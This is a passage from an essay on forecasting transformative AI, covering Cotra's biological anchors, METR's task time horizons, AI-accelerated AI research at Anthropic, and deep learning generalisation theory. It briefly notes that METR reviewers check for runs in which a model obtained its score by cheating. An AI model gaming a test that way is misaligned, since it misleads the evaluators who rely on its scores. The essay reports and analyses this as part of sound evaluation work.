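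Other starting points require stronger evidence. Karnofsky put a 15 to 30 percent chance on this being the most important century in human history, a high probability for one century among thousands. Even after allowing that we would be early in the history of a long-lived civilisation, he got a starting probability of about 1 in 1,000, roughly a hundred times too low to support his estimate. He thought the gap narrowed because the present is unusual in other ways. For example, the world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history.

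Economic growth can also count against him. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, and transformative AI would break that pattern. Karnofsky said this made him especially sceptical of dates up to 2036. Over thousands of years, however, growth has mostly accelerated, and an Open Philanthropy analysis that extended this longer trend projected explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Two centuries of steady growth seem to me a good reason not to rely on the longer trend. Karnofsky, who pointed out that he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy at the time, used the analysis only to argue that rapid change is not absurd.

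### From the brain to a quantity of computation

Ajeya Cotra's method uses more information about AI. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, and when somebody could afford it. She measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

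Cotra began with her colleague Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of how much computation a machine would need to match the human brain. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each carries a signal about 0.1 to 2 times a second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is about 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Cotra took 10^15 as her central figure and assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, 10^16, partly because human technology tends to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as its counterpart in nature.

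Running a model takes much less compute than training it, and nobody knew how much compute training a transformative model would need. Cotra therefore used several biological comparisons, or anchors, and gave each a probability.

| Anchor | Training is comparable to | Typical estimate in FLOP | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One person's learning up to the age of 32 | 10^24, raised to about 10^27 | 5% |
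| Neural network, short tasks | Training a network of about the brain's size, with feedback in seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Training only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | roughly 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, longer tasks | Training a network of about the brain's size, with feedback after hours to years | up to 10^38 | 45% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

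The remaining 10 percent covers the chance that training would take more than any of the anchors suggest.

The evolution estimate starts from nematodes, worms so numerous that they account for much of the computation in the animal kingdom. About 10^21 animals, each doing 10^4 FLOP per second, make 10^25 FLOP per second. Nervous systems have existed for about 10^16 seconds, which gives a total of 10^41 FLOP. Cotra considered this more than enough. The largest training run of 2019, for DeepMind's StarCraft player AlphaStar, used about 10^23 FLOP, which equals about a hundredth of a second of evolution on her figures.

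The neural network anchors, which have most of the weight, combine three quantities:

training compute = F × H × D

F is the compute needed to run the model for one second of its experience, 10^16 FLOP. H is the number of seconds of experience needed to tell whether the model has done well, and D is the number of such episodes in training. Cotra estimated D from the network's size, about 3 × 10^14 parameters, using a scaling law, which is a formula fitted to measurements of existing models. H was her biggest source of uncertainty. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one learning to run a research project might need months or years per attempt.

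### What Grok 4 does to the lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor is easier to check. A brain that does 10^15 FLOP per second does 10^24 FLOP in 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times as much. Even if the brain does 10^17 FLOP per second, the top of Carlsmith's range, training Grok 4 took five times as much as the brain does in those 32 years. Grok 4 did not transform the world, so current methods do not learn as efficiently as a child does.

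Cotra expected this. Existing models needed far more data than people: GPT-3 had read about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar had practised for 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also inherit knowledge from evolution that a network has to learn from scratch. So she put the median for this anchor about a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP, with a long tail beyond it. Grok 4 reached half of that. But her figure assumed 2020 algorithms, and those of 2025 got considerably more out of each operation, so in her terms Grok 4 had almost certainly passed it. The more optimistic half of the lifetime hypothesis has therefore failed, leaving only the estimates above her median.

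That barely affects the overall forecast, because Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5 percent. One of her reasons was that if so little computation were enough, some rich company would probably have built a transformative model by 2020. She had cut probability from the low end of every anchor for the same reason.

### From a quantity of computation to a date

Cotra estimated a date by forecasting how fast computation would become cheaper, how much companies would spend on it, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. *Biological Anchors*, a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives her result as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. These figures put the chance of a timeline under fifty years, counted from 2020, between 50 and 80 percent.

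Cotra soon moved to earlier dates. Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI* lists her estimates from 2022: 15 percent by 2030, 35 percent by 2036, 50 percent by 2040 and 60 percent by 2050. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, by then at METR, wrote that the forecasts about software engineering she had made that January already felt much too conservative.

Cotra's largest error was in her forecast of algorithmic progress. Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), uses John Crox's comparison of the early forecasts with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra came close on spending and on the price of computation, but she expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, and they became about three times as efficient each year. Including the growth in computation itself, the effective computation available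 for training grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she forecast.

An error of this kind compounds. Alexander describes the distance to AGI in 2020 as about twelve factors of ten. If computation grows 3.6-fold a year, covering that distance takes 22 years, and at 10.7-fold it takes 12. These figures are illustrations, because neither rate has to last, and chips, electricity and money may all limit growth.

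Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. She had no theory to predict how fast algorithms would improve, so she relied mainly on one study of image classifiers. In that study, the computation needed to match AlexNet, a well-known classifier from 2012, had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers cannot directly optimise a system that nobody has built. But later research suggested that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where there is still a lot of room for improvement, than on easy ones like AlexNet's.

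Other forecasters used the same method with different inputs. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded the safety organisation Apollo Research, changed several of Cotra's assumptions and got a median AGI date of 2030 or earlier. He also thought her model understated the uncertainty, since it used single values for uncertain rates. Crox also reached 2030 by putting Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's 2023 model, which extends Cotra's and originally had a median of 2043.

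The comparison between human technology and nature has an odder weakness. According to *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of Alexander's blog, noticed that Cotra's reference points included comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These provide little evidence about the learning algorithms of 2020, and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. A theory of deep learning could in principle replace such comparisons with a calculation. Without such a theory, the estimate of how much computation AGI needs will remain rough, however good the data on spending and prices become.

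### Changing algorithms

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. The amount of computation a task needs depends on the algorithm, and he saw no reason why the first algorithm to produce AGI should need an amount related to the brain's. He expected new methods to make Cotra's calculation irrelevant. Her model allowed for steady improvement in algorithms, but not for a sudden change like the invention of the aeroplane, which let people do something that no amount of money could have bought before.

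Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra had not made. She did not claim to know how transformative AI would come about, or that her computation estimates settled the date. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed that the method had most of the specific weaknesses he had heard about, but valued it for setting rough limits on the date. If training a network about the size of the brain would be enough to produce transformative AI, a better algorithm found in the meantime can only make the date earlier.

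So far the evidence favours Cotra on method and Yudkowsky on the date. Alexander judges that no break of the kind Yudkowsky described has happened, and that progress has come mostly from more computation and measurable gains in efficiency. But Yudkowsky also argued that AGI would probably come before the 2050s, either because deep learning would get there sooner or because people would find something better. In 2023 he said of timelines, "I'm not really seeing 50 without some kind of giant civilizational catastrophe." His objection is therefore a reason to distrust Cotra's median but not to argue for a later date, since he expected the median to be too late.

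### Computation without the wiring

Venky1024 raised a different problem in the discussion under the original post. Karnofsky's articles paid a lot of attention to the number of computations in the brain, which Venky1024 thought artificial systems would no doubt surpass if they hadn't already. Venky1024 argued that the brain's wiring mattered instead, along with the function that turns its inputs into outputs. There are infinitely many continuous functions, and an enormous number remain even if those that behave similarly are counted as one, so a fast computer is not enough to identify the right one.

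Another user replied that AGI need not run the exact algorithm of the human brain, and that a finite number of genes wires the brain. The genome does limit the size of the problem. It holds about 750 megabytes, or 6 billion bits, while the brain has at least 10^14 synapses. That is less than one bit for every 10,000 synapses, so the genome cannot list the connections one by one. It can only encode rules by which a brain grows and learns, and the individual connections have to form through growth and experience.

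Venky1024 accepted that nobody had to copy the brain exactly, but argued that the number of possible wirings was still exponentially large, so searching through them might not be feasible. This objection would be decisive if the wirings had to be tried one at a time, but gradient descent adjusts all the parameters at once and has found working settings for networks with hundreds of billions of parameters. Cotra's neural network anchors rely on this. They require a large network, a lot of data and a training rule, but no knowledge of how the brain is connected.

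The size of the genome is the weaker half of this reply, because a short recipe can still be very hard to find. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything as compact, since they would have to learn how genes build a brain or invent something equally efficient without that knowledge. The reply therefore rests mostly on learning, where the missing theory does matter. Gradient descent has found settings that work for language models, but nobody can prove that it will do the same for a transformative model. It might get stuck in poor solutions however large the network. Cotra saw no strong reason to expect that, and gave the methods of 2020 an 80 percent chance of being good enough with no more computation than her long-task anchor allows, though she could see how someone else might put it closer to a third.

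## What do measured trends in AI say about the date?

Forecasters can also set the brain aside and extrapolate from measurements of what existing models can do. The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In 2023 the best model could complete tasks that take a skilled person a few minutes. By spring 2026 the task length had risen to at least 16 hours, or two working days. If it kept doubling every four months, models would complete year-long tasks in 2028.

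### How METR measures a time horizon

The hours in a time horizon are a human expert's. A model that succeeds at a task is usually several times faster.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with the organisation's latest results, explains the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them on self-contained tasks that a computer can score. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. A model then attempts each task six times, with tools for writing and running code, and reviewers look for runs in which it got its score by cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve, which here falls from 1 towards 0 as tasks get longer:

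p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p(t) is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent horizon is h, since p is 1/2 when t equals h. The same curve gives the 80 percent horizon. If b is 1, p is 0.8 when t is a quarter of h, so a model with a 50 percent horizon of four hours has an 80 percent horizon of one hour. The fit uses the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, so the step from one hour to two counts as much as the step from ten to twenty.

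On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model with a 50 percent horizon of two hours therefore does not have an even chance of success on every two-hour task.

### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

The first five rows of this table come from METR (2026), which recalculated the horizons in January with a larger set of tasks. In March METR corrected a mistake in its fitting, and the correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent.

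| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | |
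| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

The measured doubling time of the horizon depends on the start date and the tasks used. METR found a doubling time of 196 days (about seven months) since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. With the older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days instead of 131. The new set lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, so progress looked faster although the models had not changed.

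METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, using estimates for the other 26. Measuring a model's horizon also requires tasks that the model fails. If it solves nearly every task, the fitted curve crosses 50 percent beyond the longest tasks, and small changes in the data move the crossing a long way.

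*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, uses longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand, but they are close to an extrapolation of the earlier trend.

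### From sixteen hours to a working year

A full-time job takes about 2,000 hours a year, or 125 times 16 hours. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 takes almost exactly seven doublings, since 2^7 is 128. The table counts from March 2026.

| Doubling time | Time to a 2,000-hour horizon | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 28 months | mid-2028 |
| 7 months | 49 months | spring 2030 |
| 40 months | 23 years | 2049 |

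The newer figures produce almost the same result as the first row. Going from a 40-hour week to 2,000 hours takes 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is 20 months from the November update, or July 2028.

The doubling time matters for forecasts of what will happen by 2030, but it hardly affects the fifty-year question. Even if progress slows to a tenth of its recent speed, as in the last row, the horizon reaches a working year decades before the fifty years are up. Getting there would take fifty years only if each doubling took more than seven years.

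The calculation assumes that the doublings continue. METR compared several curves with its data up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It saw no sign of the levelling off that a logistic trend would eventually show. But the early part of a logistic trend looks just like an exponential, so nobody can tell from that part of the data where the ceiling is. Someone with a theory of what these models can learn might be able to work it out. Without such a theory, the best evidence against a nearby ceiling is that growth has not yet slowed.

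A 2,000-hour horizon would also be very hard to measure. METR counts work as a single task only if it can't be split into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks. Timing two people on each of fifty year-long tasks would take a hundred person-years of work. If models reach such a horizon in 2028, researchers will probably have to infer it from other evidence.

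### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR has few tasks at the longest lengths, so a second measure is useful. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score, which lets researchers compare models tested on different benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

Points on this scale have no obvious meaning by themselves, but they can be converted roughly into time horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam uses the rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months. Benjamin Todd applied the same idea to Anthropic's internal version of the index and estimated that the strongest available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours,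 which is close to the working week in METR's November update.

This agreement is weaker support than it seems. The rule of thumb comes from models that METR had already measured, and both measures rely heavily on tests that a computer can mark. Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in several metrics and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI companies have worked hard on these subjects, partly because answers are easy to check. In reinforcement learning, a model can attempt a problem many times, and training reinforces whatever produced the correct answers. This is harder to do where nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good. A fourth metric, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, although Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

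### What the tasks leave out

METR rejects the idea that an eight-hour horizon would let AI automate every job, although Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share METR's chart as a sign that AI will soon replace much of the world's knowledge work. METR's human testers had little context, so they resembled new employees more than people who knew a project well. Its tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions and a score, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. Models did worse on METR's messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

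If models started lower on other kinds of work but improved at the same rate, the delay would be short. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, with less reliable data for many of them, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If models' horizon on some kind of work were a thousand times shorter, it would need ten more doublings, or about six years at seven months each. Work on which models barely improved would be a much greater obstacle.

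Judgement is the most likely example. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests for AI. METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to test is close to choosing what to research, so the failure to design useful tests is a more direct reason for caution in forecasting than another high programming score would be for optimism. However, that failure covers one type of task at one time, and neither result shows how fast models are improving.

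Naam makes the most detailed case against reading the charts as forecasts. He compares them with records from inside AI companies. He calculates that on real research work, models succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allowed for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The horizons predicted from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the difference may arise because an expert who knows the project works up to ten times as fast as METR's testers, so the same task counts as shorter.

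Naam accepts that exponential growth would soon make up for such a gap. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 20 months at the recent rate. His stronger claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend predicted. Growing from 16 minutes to 2,000 hours requires almost 13 doublings, which would take seven and a half years if each took seven months and 43 years if each took forty months. If a doubling in real work took more than four years, the horizon would not reach year-long tasks within fifty years.

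The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) make a rate that slow look unlikely so far. The paper gives estimated success rates for agents, models that use tools to work through a task by themselves.

| Human time needed | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents succeeded more often at tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March at tasks of two to four hours. At this lower success rate, the horizon more than doubled in seven months. This and Naam's finding could both be right if agents are improving at long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable at short ones. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave to agents. A forecaster who expects transformative AI to need dependable work should give more weight to Naam's measure. A success rate of 46 percent is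 already useful where people can easily check results and discard the failures.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The calculations so far have assumed a constant doubling time, but it would shrink if AI took over more of the work of improving AI. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, better models would help researchers find better algorithms, which would produce still better models. In its strongest form, the software-only singularity, it would continue for a long time even if nobody built another chip.

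Whether the process speeds up or fades depends on how quickly further improvements get harder. As an invented example, suppose that software twice as good makes research twice as fast, but that each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. Each doubling then takes 1.5/2, or three quarters, as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the total time for any number of doublings stays below

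1 + 3/4 + (3/4)² + (3/4)³ + … = 4 years

In practice, a lack of chips for experiments or some other limit would eventually stop the acceleration. If each doubling instead took three times as much research as the last, each would take 1.5 times as long, and progress would slow down. No theory of deep learning predicts how much more research each doubling takes, so forecasters have to estimate it from how fast AI companies have been improving their models.

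METR worked inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, trying to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's internal capability index, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty. If so, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times its earlier pace.

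The result surprised people who knew the field well. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic's own estimates had risen quickly, from at least 1.5 times when the company released Claude Opus 5.5 in September to 1.7 times later, but had not reached 2.

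Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Based on the METR report, Cotra thinks it already has. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

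Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders cannot check it. The evidence METR published also has weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these answers very little weight, because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company as much.

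The cause is also in dispute. Naam writes that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the gain. They leave open how much came from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason, but companies can also spend more on other inputs.

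OpenAI's report suggests that AI assists researchers more than it replaces them. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 percent at launching them and 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Researchers nevertheless use them heavily. The median researcher's use in October would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices, and the median respondent to a survey said a team would give up 30 percent of its computing power to keep its coding agents for three months. Anthropic's staff also told METR that research advances mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous work.

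Earlier this year, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He changed his mind this autumn, and in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Rapid progress in subjects with checkable answers was part of what persuaded him, so his argument depends on how closely AI research resembles those subjects. Much of AI research produces a number, such as a lower loss or a higher score, but deciding which experiments to run does not, and the models METR tested were poor at a closely related task.

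### Limits on money, power and data

Feedback from AI research could shorten the doubling time, while limits on resources could lengthen it. The computation used to train leading models has grown more than fourfold a year, but the best chips improve by only about 35 percent a year, so most of the growth has come from higher spending. If a training run costs $10bn and the budget triples every year, a run will cost $2.4 trillion after five years and more than the annual output of the world economy after nine. Companies also need new training data, as well as power stations and chip factories that take years to build. Growth at recent rates therefore cannot continue much beyond 2030.

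Models can generate some of the data by solving problems, with developers keeping the correct solutions for the next round of training. This works best where a computer can check the answer, so a shortage of human data would probably widen the gap between models' performance in mathematics and their performance in work that needs judgement.

A slowdown around 2030 is a good reason to doubt that AI will keep its current pace for decades, but a weaker reason to expect a timeline over fifty years. At a doubling time of four months, the horizon reaches a working year before the limits take effect, and at seven months it does so at about the same time. If transformative AI needed a horizon a thousand times longer than a working year, and each further doubling took forty months, the ten extra doublings would take 33 years and end around 2063. The limits would rule out a timeline under fifty years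 only if they nearly stopped progress, or if transformative AI needed something that longer tasks do not measure.

Physical skill may be such a thing. Moravec's paradox is the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that some tasks that are hard for people are easy to automate, and the reverse. Computers beat people at chess long before a robot could tidy a kitchen. One explanation is that perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so they are far more complex than they feel. Programming and mathematics are recent human inventions, and METR's tasks involve a lot of both. If the paradox holds, AI that speeds up research done on computers should arrive well before high-level machine intelligence, which has to beat people at every task.

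### Kokotajlo, Erdil and the fifty-year question

Ege Erdil made this kind of argument when he worked at Epoch AI. In a discussion with his colleague Matthew Barnett on its podcast, he pointed to slow progress on common sense, physical work and carrying out long plans. They forecast when US economic growth would exceed 5 percent a year, as a sign that AI had transformed the economy. Erdil's median was around 2055 to 2060 and Barnett's was 2035 to 2040. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, Erdil expected the full automation of remote work to take about 30 years.

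In November 2026 Erdil, by then at Google DeepMind, discussed timelines with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). They agreed on more than Patel had expected and disagreed mainly about the software-only singularity. Erdil gave it a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years, because he thought the evidence was too weak to show that the feedback would continue through many factors of ten before fading. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent.

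Kokotajlo considered it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027, though he said it might take until 2028 or 2029. He expected progress to accelerate greatly after that, and AI's present weaknesses, such as its need for so much data, to disappear fairly quickly. His forecast has changed a lot, since in the distribution that Ord described earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo gave only a 27 percent chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2028. Most of the dates the press still attributes to him predate this change.

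The AI Futures Project also revised its timelines after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi disagrees slightly with its forecast that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, and puts the probability not far below 50 percent. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if it had not nearly happened by the end of 2028. He also warns that small changes in an exponential trend can greatly change a predicted date, and that companies or governments may decide to slow down.

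These forecasters all reacted to much the same evidence at the same time, and most of them know one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent observers. Erdil's forecast is more informative because he still doubts the fastest scenarios. According to Patel, Erdil's median date for full automation is now 2040. If "full automation" means roughly what it meant in 2025, his median has moved about fifteen years earlier. For 2027, he predicts AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and robots that fold laundry at about human speed. The robots would be a notable success because folding laundry is the kind of task that is hard for machines under Moravec's paradox.

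Another prominent sceptic, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, takes recursive self-improvement seriously. But in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argues that no achievement in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he still expects the jobs of the future to be radically different. If he is right, transformative AI could arrive years after the abilities behind it, as Ord also expects.

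Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so he gives it at least an even chance of happening within fourteen years. His earlier forecasts, which Patel treated as remarkably slow, also had medians well under fifty years away. Although Erdil can be cited against Kokotajlo, he still thinks a timeline under fifty years is more likely than not.

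## How much of deep learning does theory explain?

None of these forecasts relied on a theory of why deep learning works. Venky1024 thought no such theory existed, and in April 2026 fourteen researchers who are trying to build one came close to agreeing. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes current understanding as "primitive". According to the paper, training methods are still discovered largely by trial and error, and theory plays little part in everyday practice. Simon, Kunin and colleagues nevertheless expect a theory to emerge, because existing theory can already explain some parts of deep learning in detail.

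### What classical theory predicted

Long before deep learning succeeded, theorists had an answer to when a model will generalise. They looked at the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data. The gap should be small if training chooses from a limited set of formulas, but it may be large if the set is so rich that, whatever the data, some formula in it would fit.

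One measure of richness is Rademacher complexity. Suppose that each of n training examples has one of two labels, +1 or −1. Discard the true labels, assign new ones by tossing a coin, and find the formula in the set that matches the coin tosses best. The Rademacher complexity, R, is the average score of that best match, where 0 is what blind guessing would score and 1 is a perfect fit. With high probability,

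test error ≤ training error + R + a term that shrinks as n grows

where both errors are fractions between 0 and 1. If the set contains a single formula, R is 0, and the training error is a good guide to the test error. If R is 1, the inequality allows a test error of 100 percent, so it guarantees nothing.

Statisticians concluded from this kind of reasoning that as a model gets larger, its test error should first fall, because it captures more of the pattern in the data, and then rise as it begins to overfit. The best model is at the bottom of this U-shaped curve. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes a textbook's claim that a model with no training error will typically generalise poorly.

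### Networks that memorise random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) in effect ran the coin-toss test on real networks. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories. One network had about 1.65 million parameters, or 33 for every training image. They trained it with the true labels and then, from scratch, with random labels.

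| Labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

With ten categories, guessing would score about 10 percent. The network had memorised 50,000 random labels, which took only a few times as long as learning the real ones. On ImageNet, with more than a million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger network memorised 95.2 percent of the random labels, although nobody had adjusted its settings for the task.

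Both runs used the same network, images and training rule, but changing the labels increased the gap from 14 percentage points to 90. Any bound that depends only on the network and the training rule must hold for both runs, so it can't be below 90 points even for the true labels. The classical inequality is still correct, but R is close to 1 for such a network, so the inequality doesn't explain why the gap is small with the true labels.

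Engineers often restrain a network with regularisation, which means techniques that discourage overfitting, such as penalising large parameters, but this doesn't solve the puzzle. The network in the table used neither of the two techniques that Zhang and colleagues tested, and adding both raised its accuracy on new images only from 85.75 to 89.05 percent. They concluded that regularisation helps but is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. Ten years later, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) presents the puzzle in much the same terms: the set of functions that a network can learn is not simple, yet the network generalises well.

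### Double descent

When Belkin and colleagues enlarged their models beyond the size at which the training error reached zero, they found that the U-shaped curve was incomplete. The test error peaked at that size, as classical theory would suggest, and then fell again, usually below the bottom of the U, a pattern called double descent. In one experiment, they trained models with different numbers of features on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The model with 10,000 features, just enough to fit every training image, was useless on new images. Models with many more features did better than the best of the small models.

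Their explanation is that a model at the peak can fit the data in only one way, and the resulting fit usually swings wildly between the data points. A larger model can fit the same data in many ways, and the training rule favours fits with small parameters, which tend to be smoother. When they fitted curves to ten points, the overall size of the parameters was about 695 with 40 features and 159 with 4,000.

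The same reasoning implies that more data can make a model perform worse. A model that is comfortably large for 1,000 examples may be only just large enough for 10,000, which puts it at the peak. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) cites experiments in which this happened to deep networks, but most of the mathematical analyses it lists cover simplified settings, often linear models. Theorists suspect that training favours simple functions in deep networks in general, but nobody has found the right measure of simplicity, and Simon and colleagues still list the claim as an open problem.

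*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) disputes that double descent is a mystery of deep learning. Researchers had described it three decades earlier, and it also occurs in linear models. Newer bounds, called PAC-Bayes bounds, can track it because larger models are often easier to compress. A bound that measures the trained network itself avoids the problem that Zhang and colleagues found, since its value can differ between true and random labels. But it can only be computed after training, so it is less useful for predicting what training will produce.

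Double descent may matter little for language models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size. Belkin and colleagues estimated that a network would need about a billion parameters to reach the peak on ImageNet, roughly one for each combination of image and category. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of parameters, but they train on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). By the same rough count, they are well short of the peak. So their success on unseen text is less surprising than their ability to write working programs after learning to predict text.

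### Why training might have failed

The low training error needs an explanation too. Gradient descent is guaranteed to find the lowest loss only under certain conditions, usually that the loss is convex. A convex loss is bowl-shaped, so every downhill path leads to the lowest level. A deep network's loss is not convex. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) lists the difficulties that researchers had identified by then. Training might get stuck in a local minimum, a dip well above the lowest point, or slow to a crawl where the loss is nearly flat. The slopes might also grow or shrink exponentially as the computer calculates them layer by layer.

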